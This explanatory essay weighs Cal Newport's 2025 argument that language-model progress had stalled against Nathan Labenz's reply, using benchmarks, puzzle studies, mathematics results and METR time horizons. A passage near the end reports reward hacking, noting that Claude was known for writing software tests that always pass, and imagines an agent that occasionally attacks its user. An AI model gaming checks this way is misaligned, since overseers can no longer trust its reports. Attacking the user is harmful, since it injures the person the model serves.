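# Nathan Labenz's reply to the 2025 claim that AI progress was stalling

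## Newport's case that progress had stalled

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5, the long-awaited successor to its March 2023 model, GPT-4. Many users complained, and some commentators concluded that the technology could not improve much further. On 12 August The New Yorker published *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, in which Cal Newport argued that language models, the programs that power chatbots, might advance only gradually in the next few years. Newport is an associate professor of computer science at Georgetown University who, according to Dartmouth, studies the theory of distributed systems. Newport also writes about technology and culture for general readers.

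Newport repeated the argument on NPR later that month and on the podcast Lost Debate on 10 September. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, replied to it in a conversation with Erik Torenberg on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), released on 14 October. The Cognitive Revolution reran the conversation later that month. Both Newport and Labenz worried about what AI does to the people who use it, but Labenz disagreed with Newport's view that the large leaps in the models' ability had ended, at least for a while. He thought their ability was still rising on trend.

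### Pretraining, post-training and the scaling law

A language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Post-training then refines the model, for example so that it follows instructions. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This method produced the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", and so use more computation before they answer.

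Newport's story begins with a paper about pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured the "loss" of each, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. They found that loss falls as a power law when a model gets bigger:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. The loss follows laws of the same form for the amount of training text and for computing power. For computing power the exponent is 0.050, so a tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

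Newport's description of this as "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick" is misleading. Plotted on ordinary axes, the loss drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The law Kaplan and colleagues published already included diminishing returns, and they added that the trend must eventually flatten. People were excited by the abilities that seemed to appear as the loss fell.

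The paper gives no formula connecting the two. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so a 5% cut might come with a new skill at arithmetic or with nothing a user would notice. Small improvements can also matter a great deal on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works out the simplest case. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, then the length of task it finishes with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, the model has even odds of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has even odds of finishing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Real models break both assumptions, but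 the example still shows that one measure can level off while another rises steeply, so a claim about abilities needs evidence from tests of those abilities.

### From bigger models to tuned ones

Newport's argument begins with a run of successes. GPT-3, in 2020, was much larger than GPT-2 and far better. GPT-4 was another obvious leap. Both gains came from more pretraining, and many people in the industry came to believe that further scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide variety of tasks.

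OpenAI and xAI then scaled up again and gained less than they had hoped. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling staff that the company's next large model, code-named Orion, would be significantly better than GPT-4. By November, The Information was reporting that Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Elon Musk's xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, many times the computing power that OpenAI had reportedly used for GPT-4, but Grok 3 did not clearly outperform its rivals. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now "looking for the next thing".

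Newport's best evidence is that the companies then turned to post-training. OpenAI released reasoning models from o1 to o3-pro, Anthropic made post-training central to its Claude 4 family, and xAI did much the same with Grok 4. In Newport's analogy, pretraining builds a car and post-training tunes it. GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but the companies then switched from building to tuning, and no amount of tuning turns a Camry into a Ferrari. Executives have reasons to talk up their products, but their spending is harder to dismiss. Still, the switch shows only that post-training had become the better investment, not that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

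Newport then argued that the new gains were narrow. GPT-5 wrote better code than earlier models and more natural prose, and Newport said so. One popular YouTube reviewer got a much better chess game out of it than out of an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, yet found the older GPT-4o better at making a video thumbnail and a birthday invitation. To Newport this looked like the targeted improvement of a software update. GPT-5 itself seemed less a new model than a package of recent post-trained ones, with a component that sends each question to a suitable model. (Technical faults at the launch did not help the first impressions.)

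Newport made this case more strongly on NPR on 23 August, in NSPR's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025). He said that some time after GPT-4, progress "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter", and that the idea that a bigger model would be a much smarter one had "stopped working across the board". Newport gave no loss figures for Orion or Grok 3, so his curve describes perceived ability rather than the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured. His evidence that it had flattened was press reports, reviews and the companies' change of direction.

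The large remaining obstacle to Newport's case was that reasoning models had been scoring much higher on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models. He used two studies to discount those scores.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple released in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The other two puzzles involve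 swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

The researchers ran 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty, using o3-mini, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared some of these with versions that do not write out their reasoning. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles every model's accuracy fell to around zero, starting at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the chains of thought got shorter, although the models had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution procedure into the prompt made no real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that worked examples of River Crossing were rarer on the web, which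 fits the view that the models imitate solutions more than they work them out.

Critics soon replied. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also objected to the demand for full lists of moves. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks, though Lawsen admitted running too few trials for proper statistics.

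The objection about length is weaker than it first looks. Lawsen calculated that a limit of 64,000 tokens would run out at 12 or 13 disks, but most of the models had failed before nine. Lawsen argued that models cut their lists of moves short before reaching the limit, and some outputs did include remarks to that effect. In a later revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest Hanoi puzzles and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before length was a concern.

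An independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), supports Apple on the Tower of Hanoi but mostly contradicts it on River Crossing. The replication tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the full solution was not an obstacle. The model still failed at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four and struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

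Sinha and colleagues noted that models solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle followed a correct plan for many moves before they made a mistake, and concluded that the models' difficulty was in carrying out the plan. To isolate this, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and keeps a running total of the numbers as the researchers name words from the list. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was almost perfect on the first word when answering without written reasoning, but by the fifteenth, fewer than half its runs were still free of error. Later accuracy also dropped when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns.

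Reasoning models did not suffer from that second problem, and the best of them was GPT-5. Its reasoning version carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, against 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet. This result weakens Newport's case, because the model that supposedly confirmed the stall led by a factor of nearly five on something close to the weakness Apple had exposed. However, this is a single artificial task, far removed from office work. By November another group had engineered a way around the weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many model calls that solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without an error. Its designers agreed with Apple that a single model working alone will almost surely go wrong somewhere in so long a sequence.

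### Arizona State's letters

The second study appeared in the same month as GPT-5. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can reason about anything unlike its training examples. Nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models were trained on, so the Arizona State University researchers trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. One rule moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another rotates the string by one position and gives PPLEA. The models learned to apply two rules in a row and write down the result of the first before applying the second.

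The models were right 100% of the time on combinations of rules from the training set, 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar rules, and never on unfamiliar rules. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on every string of three or five letters. In some tests the models wrote the correct intermediate step and then a wrong answer. They also wrote wrong steps but reached the right answer in tests where the order of the two rules did not matter. Adding a tiny share of the missing cases, about 0.015%, to the training data quickly fixed the failure on new rules. Zhao and colleagues called this kind of reasoning a "brittle mirage", and Newport quoted the phrase.

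Goedecke raised three objections in the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*. The model in the first version of the study was tiny, with about 600,000 parameters. Shifting letters follows a fixed procedure, so the task gives reasoning models no opportunity to notice a mistake and try another approach, as they characteristically do. The study also did not compare the model with people, who tend to reason badly outside the fields they know too.

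A revised version addresses the first of these objections. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned two established open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter tasks. On new combinations of known rules, the two fine-tuned models scored 8.52% and 0.01%. The other two objections stand, and the method has a further limit. Training a model on a few letter rules shows what narrow training teaches, whereas companies train on an enormous variety of problems. Zhao and colleagues conceded that they could not measure how far a test lies from a commercial model's training data. Their paper included one example from a commercial product, in which Google's Gemini correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal one. For *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, The Decoder's reporter put the same question to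 GPT-5's reasoning version and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both got it right.

In later experiments, the result depended on the training. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps then solved problems of eight and eleven steps. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports significant success in some cases on unfamiliar visual puzzles, with suitable data formats.

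Researchers were still arguing about Apple's results a year later, but the argument had shifted to whether the steps a model writes out explain its successes. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the results "wrong" and blamed a training quirk in models that were by then obsolete. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State thought Apple had found a real limit on how many steps a model can follow, which newer models had since raised. He did not dispute what the models could do. In May 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics.

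Both studies tested models at only one point in time, so they cannot show how quickly the models were improving, which is what Newport and Labenz disagreed about. Neither side made much of this limitation. The studies do show that reasoning models are less dependable than their benchmark scores suggest, for long exact procedures and for narrowly trained models.

### What Newport predicted

The word "stalled" comes from The New Yorker's sub-heading for the essay. Newport's own forecast is milder. If the moderate critics are right, AI tools will make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years. Newport expected programming and academia to change dramatically, and a few occupations, such as voice acting, to more or less disappear. Most people would use AI regularly but in a limited way, and it might not massively disrupt the job market. In a blog version of the essay, *What if AI Doesn't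 Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport came closer to the sub-heading by asking whether today's AI could be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while".

The forecast was also limited in time and subject. On NPR, Newport offered reassurance about "the next five years" and called the farther future "a different question". The essay is about language models, and it reports psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus's view that new techniques might still bring AGI in the 2030s. Newport added that investment in language models could lead to other designs that do automate jobs, and urged governments to use the "reprieve" to prepare regulation. Fast, broad progress in language models within those five years would therefore count directly against the forecast, but a breakthrough from a quite different method would not disprove it. A slow year for language models would not have proved Newport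 right about AI in general.

### The same reading elsewhere

Others shared Newport's doubts. Marcus, who had doubted the scaling laws since 2022, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". An article published in The Conversation on 11 August, and republished by the University of Edinburgh as *GPT-5*, suggested that the model's new component for routing questions might be an admission that language models could not get much better. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

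The Obsolete newsletter article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attacked this coverage and found some of it careless. The New Scientist reporter had relied on two benchmarks on which GPT-4 already scored 86% and 67%, so no later model could repeat GPT-4's leap. The Financial Times had quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, on the turn towards practical applications, but left out his next sentence, which said that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper amended its article after he complained.

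By then the idea had reached Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate who did not share it, said that many people there already considered GPT-5 a failure. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were overhyped. Soon afterwards, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H20 chips, which export controls had blocked. Obsolete described these events together but cited no official who connected the chip decision with GPT-5. The closest evidence of a link was a think-tank researcher's comment in the Financial Times that a different policy, helping other countries adopt American AI, probably reflected a changed belief about how likely a sudden leap to AGI was.

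## Labenz's reply and the examples behind it

Besides hosting The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz founded Waymark, a small company whose product runs on commercial models from the large developers.

Labenz's reply to Newport, *Is AI Slowing Down?* (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025), begins by separating the question of whether AI is good for people, now or in the long run, from the question of whether its abilities are still advancing. On the first, Labenz largely agreed with Newport, who had watched students at work and concluded that AI did not necessarily make them faster but did spare them mental strain. Labenz admitted to the same habit, saying that when he codes, he often tells the model to try again because he does not want to read what it wrote. But he rejected the step from these present harms to the comforting thought, as he paraphrased it, "don't worry, it's flatlining".

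Labenz even counted his laziness as evidence of progress. He can indulge it only because the models have become good enough that trying again might work. That is weak evidence on its own, since people misjudge how much AI helps them. (Labenz himself discussed a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.)

Labenz was also arguing against a stronger claim than Newport had made in writing. In the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's rerun, *Is AI Stalling Out?*, he quoted Newport as arguing that progress on language models "has stalled". Those words came from the magazine's sub-heading, and Newport's own forecast was milder. Labenz found it easiest to refute the claim that GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4. Refuting it shows that progress had not stalled since 2023, but does not show how fast the models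 were improving by the summer of 2025.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Labenz thought the total change since GPT-4 had become hard to see. GPT-4 came out soon after ChatGPT, when the technology was new to many people. Before GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and others, and each brought part of the improvement, so users compared GPT-5 with a model only a few months old. OpenAI's confusing model names also made the change harder to see.

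OpenAI's own documents support this. Its *GPT-5 System Card* presents GPT-5's fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and its reasoning model as the successor to o3. Some of the gains over o3 were small. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rises from 83.3% to 85.7%, and the score on a test of real software repairs rises from 69.1% to 74.9%. Newport and Labenz could both accept these figures, because Newport was judging the latest improvement while Labenz was judging the total improvement across successive models.

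Expectations were also very high. Labenz recalled that OpenAI had been posting pictures of the Death Star, and that people assumed the Death Star was the model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds that GPT-5 arrived much later than OpenAI had promised, while the company's leaders kept raising expectations. Quartz reported that within an hour on launch night, traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month from 75% to 14%.

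Labenz also pointed to the router, which chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model. He said that it was broken at launch and that "all of the queries were going to the dumb model", so many people's first answers were worse than o3's. Altman confirmed the fault in a statement the next day, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted. He wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, but he did not say that every question had gone to the weaker model. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting the rule for choosing between models, which suggests that the outage was not the only problem.

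The fault explains the mood on the first day better than it explains Newport's argument. Newport's essay appeared four days after Altman announced the repair, and developers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API got the reasoning model directly, without the router. One of the loudest complaints was about the new model's colder manner, which had nothing to do with the fault. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that users disliked this manner so much that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

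Another reason, Torenberg suggested, was that few people do advanced mathematics or physics in their daily lives, so most would not notice improvements there. Most of Labenz's examples came from such work.

### Context windows

The exception is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Labenz said it had grown "100X". He recalled that users of the original GPT-4 could supply about 15 pages and had to choose them carefully.

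The factor depends on which models you compare. OpenAI's *GPT-4* lists a context window of 8,192 tokens, and Microsoft's *gpt-4-32k* lists 32,768 for a larger version. Among newer models, Google Cloud's *Long context* lists 1 million tokens as standard for Google's Gemini models, while GPT-5 has 400,000, of which at most 272,000 can be input.

| Increase in window size | To GPT-5 (400,000) | To Gemini (1 million) |
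|---|---|---|
| From standard GPT-4 (8,192) | 49 times | 122 times |
| From the larger GPT-4 (32,768) | 12 times | 31 times |

Labenz's figure is fair if it compares the version of GPT-4 that most people had with the longest context windows in common use two years later. GPT-5's window is only about twelve times as long as that of the larger version of the original GPT-4.

A large context window is useful only if the model can find and use what is in it. Labenz's claim that Gemini could reason over dozens of papers "with really high fidelity" was too generous for 2025. Chroma's *Context Rot* describes tests of 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, in which performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

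GPT-5 was still a clear improvement. In one of OpenAI's tests, a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. With two such requests and up to about 128,000 tokens of text, o3 scored 55.0% and GPT-5 scored 95.2%. When the text was up to twice as long, GPT-5's score fell to 86.8%.

Since then OpenAI's windows have grown to about the million tokens that Gemini already offered, and models have become much better at using them. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 article, reports scores for three leading models that all accepted about a million tokens. With eight hidden requests and inputs near that limit, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Later in the year GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-request test at 512,000 to 1 million tokens, according to Willison. OpenAI's developer documentation,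 *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million. The weakness that remained in 2025 has largely disappeared from these test results, but the tests measure retrieval, which is easier than reasoning over dozens of papers.

### Mathematics

When Torenberg asked what Newport had missed about reasoning models, Labenz started with mathematics. He said GPT-4 had struggled with high-school problems. In the summer of 2025, reasoning models from more than one company reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, without tools.

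Labenz also recalled that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from 2% to around 25% in about a year. OpenAI's figures support the second number, with GPT-5 scoring 26.3% and o3 15.8%. Both models could write and run Python code, so this was not unaided reasoning. A year later, the benchmark had little room left to measure progress, as OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level.

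Labenz was least accurate about news from the day of the recording. He said someone had just taken days or weeks to solve a "super challenging problem" set by the mathematician Terence Tao, on which leading mathematicians had needed 18 months to make progress. He added that he had not yet absorbed the details. His description fits an announcement of 11 September 2025, which Poiroux (2025) posted in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* on a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

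Mathematicians had already solved the problem, proving the prime number theorem in 1896. It states that the number of primes below a large number x is approximately x/ln(x), and the strong form also limits how far an estimate of this kind can be off. Lichtman and Han explained in *Gauss* (2025) that Tao and Alex Kontorovich set a challenge in January 2024 to write a proof of the strong form in Lean. Others had already done this for the ordinary theorem in several other proof languages. Gauss, an AI agent built by the company Math, Inc., produced most of the Lean version, about 25,000 lines with some 1,100 theorems and definitions. Human experts supplied structure and reviewed the key steps.

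So Labenz mistook a translation of known mathematics for a discovery. The translation was still impressive, because formalization is slow, exacting work, and Math, Inc. estimated that it saved many months or even years. AI formalization then advanced quickly. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) describes how Gauss formalized the proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. Gauss took two weeks, starting from only the original paper, and the whole project was about 200,000 lines long. Later, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes, a team of Claude agents formalized Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks.

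AI systems also helped prove new theorems. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in May 2026, and in November Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. The theorem that Gauss formalized estimates how many primes lie below x, and the Riemann hypothesis implies a far tighter limit on the error in that estimate, roughly the square root of x. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000.

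Labenz was right about the trend, although the example he drew it from was wrong in September 2025. Progress in mathematics over the following 14 months was not "steady but gradual."

### Science and other kinds of AI

Labenz's boldest claim was that newer models could sometimes add to human knowledge, which GPT-4 could not do. His main example outside mathematics was Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini. By his account, Google's team divided the scientific method into steps, such as reviewing the literature, generating hypotheses, evaluating them and designing experiments. They wrote optimized prompts for each step and let the system work on unsolved problems, in one case for days, at a cost of hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars. For a virology question that had stumped scientists for years, the system proposed the answer that researchers had already confirmed in the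 laboratory but not yet published.

Labenz said these were things that "literally nobody knew before", but by his own account the researchers already knew them, and the system reached the same conclusion independently. An unpublished result makes a good test because the model cannot simply have read the answer, but the test is easier if the researchers' earlier publications were already close to that answer. Labenz did not discuss how close they were. He did point out that the system could not run experiments, so it could not have confirmed the hypothesis itself.

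The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since settled the general point, because it gave mathematicians something nobody had known. The evidence for laboratory science is less direct. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, up from 52.6% for Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. That is a fast improvement, but the benchmark measures performance on set tasks rather than the ability to make discoveries.

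Labenz's other scientific example was new antibiotics from a group at MIT. He acknowledged that the group used relatively narrow models built for biology rather than a chatbot. He said the resulting compounds attack bacteria in a new way and work on strains that resist existing drugs, though they still had to go through the usual process before any patient could take them. He argued that people equate AI with chatbots and so overlook progress elsewhere, including in self-driving cars and robots.

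That is a fair complaint about the public debate, but it does not count against Newport, whose forecast covered language models and who allowed that other designs might do more. Labenz needed a further argument to connect the two kinds of model, so he pointed out that text and image models had begun as separate systems and then merged. GPT-4 could not take images at launch, but by September 2025 Google's image model, Nano Banana, could combine two photographs and add a caption on request. Labenz expected biology, materials science and robotics to go the same way. He thought a model that could reason in language and also had a "sixth sense" for possible materials would look something like superintelligence, even if its poetry was no better than a person's.

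Some of this is visible in late 2026. Anthropic now tests its general models on robotics and protein design. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and the related Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% at designing proteins that bind to a target. The scores do not show that the merger Labenz predicted has happened, because a language model can do such work by writing code and operating specialist tools. Labenz gave an example of this, a "virtual lab" at Stanford in which language-model agents used specialist biology tools to design treatments for new strains of the virus that causes COVID-19.

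### What Labenz conceded

Labenz said the models' abilities were jagged and that people would keep finding weaknesses. His favourite example was a photograph of a tic-tac-toe board on which one player has made a mistake, so the other can force a win. When he asked whether anyone could force a win, models almost always replied that tic-tac-toe is a solved game and that a player can always get a draw. Only the latest generation had started to get it right, and only sometimes. The failure resembles the one Apple's researchers suspected in their puzzles, where a model repeats something familiar and misses what is different about the current case.

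He was equally cautious about scaling, which he said "is not a law of nature". The pattern had held as models grew through many orders of magnitude, but he knew of no principle that guaranteed it would continue. He was also unsure whether it had already petered out or the companies had found a faster way to improve their models. He agreed with Newport that GPT-5's gains came from post-training rather than a bigger model.

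Labenz could also imagine AI agents losing momentum because of bad behaviour, not a lack of ability. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its reward without doing what its developers wanted. Claude, for example, was notorious for writing software tests that always pass. Each new generation reduced such behaviour, often by a large fraction, but never removed it. Labenz described a hypothetical model that could do two weeks of work for $100 but had a one in 10,000 chance of seriously attacking the person it was working for. Many people might refuse to use it. Labenz would consider that a failure to solve a safety problem, not a stall in capabilities, which is the distinction he had started from.

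Labenz's case for urgency did not depend on exactly how fast AI would advance. Whether powerful AI came in 2027, 2029 or 2031, he wanted people to start preparing immediately and would welcome any extra time. He would "much rather be mocked" because events took twice as long as he had expected than be unprepared when they came. That reasoning works if preparing early does little harm compared with being unprepared. Expecting too much can also be expensive, as Torenberg had pointed out earlier in the conversation. Seven technology companies made up a third of the American stock market, and spending on AI had passed 1% of GDP, so the economy was already relying on further progress. But Labenz was asking for thought and preparation, not more investment. Newport also wanted governments to prepare, and believed slower progress would give them time. Labenz thought the worst mistake would be to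 dismiss the possibility of big changes and see no need to prepare.

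## How large the gains were and what drove them

Newport saw GPT-5 as a smaller advance than GPT-4. Labenz thought the two advances were similar in size, although he admitted that no single number could settle the question. The answer depends largely on which models and tests one compares.

### Why the old benchmarks could not show another leap

In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead of with rivals from the same summer, and re-examined the two benchmarks behind New Scientist's verdict of "modest gains". On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

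GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU, which left only 14 for any later model to gain. A benchmark with so little room left is called saturated. Measured by failure rate instead of score, GPT-5's improvement on HumanEval was larger than GPT-4's. GPT-4 cut the failure rate from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, while GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five. Neither measure is obviously the right one, so these benchmarks don't show which leap was bigger.

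Scores rose more on harder tests, which left more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65% (OpenAI's own figure was 74.9%). On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024 and GPT-5 Pro nearly 97%. These comparisons tend to exaggerate progress, because researchers design new benchmarks that current models fail, so the first model to do well on one looks especially impressive. The price of processing a million tokens also fell about elevenfold, from $37.50 with GPT-4 to $3.44 with GPT-5, though a lower price is not a gain in ability.

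### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon gets round the problem by putting old and new models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

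P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model worked, and models usually finish much faster. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidy pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity work, and the people METR times are new to the project.

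According to Obsolete, METR put GPT-3's time horizon at nine seconds and GPT-4's at five minutes, which is about 5.1 doublings. The horizon doubled about 4.8 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Step | Increase | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (9 seconds) to GPT-4 (5 minutes) | 33 times | 34 months | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 (5 minutes) to GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes) | 27 times | 29 months | 6.1 months |

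Lovely thought the smaller multiple for GPT-5 suggested a relative slowdown, but noted that GPT-5 had arrived sooner. The slowdown disappears after adjusting for the shorter gap.

These figures are less precise than their decimals imply. METR (2026) warned that its suite has only about 230 tasks, so its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The doubling time since GPT-4 would be 7.7 months if GPT-5's true horizon were half the estimate, and 5.0 months if it were twice the estimate. The overall trend is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

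A more awkward problem for Labenz is that equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in that easier range, against about a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. By this measure GPT-5 was still a big advance but a smaller one than GPT-4, which supports Newport's view better than the arguments he used.

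Newport was also right that GPT-5 improved only a little on the models just before it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it with o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes. But o3 was less than four months old. GPT-5's increase of one half over o3 in that time amounts to a doubling about every six and a half months, the same pace as before.

### Testing Labenz's extrapolation

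Labenz asked whether people believed "in straight lines on graphs". GPT-5 was slightly above METR's line, so he saw no reason to change his mind. He then extended the line by assuming that task length would double every four months, which would take it from two hours to 16 after one year and 128 after two. That rate was a bold assumption, since Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. At the seven-month rate, two hours would grow to less than seven after a year.

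METR's next results were above even the faster trend line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at 16 hours or more. Mythos Preview therefore reached Labenz's one-year figure about four months early.

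| Date | Two hours, doubling every four months | Highest figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3 hours | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | 5 hours | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | 8 hours | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | 23 hours | about one working week |

METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. Only 19 of its software tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

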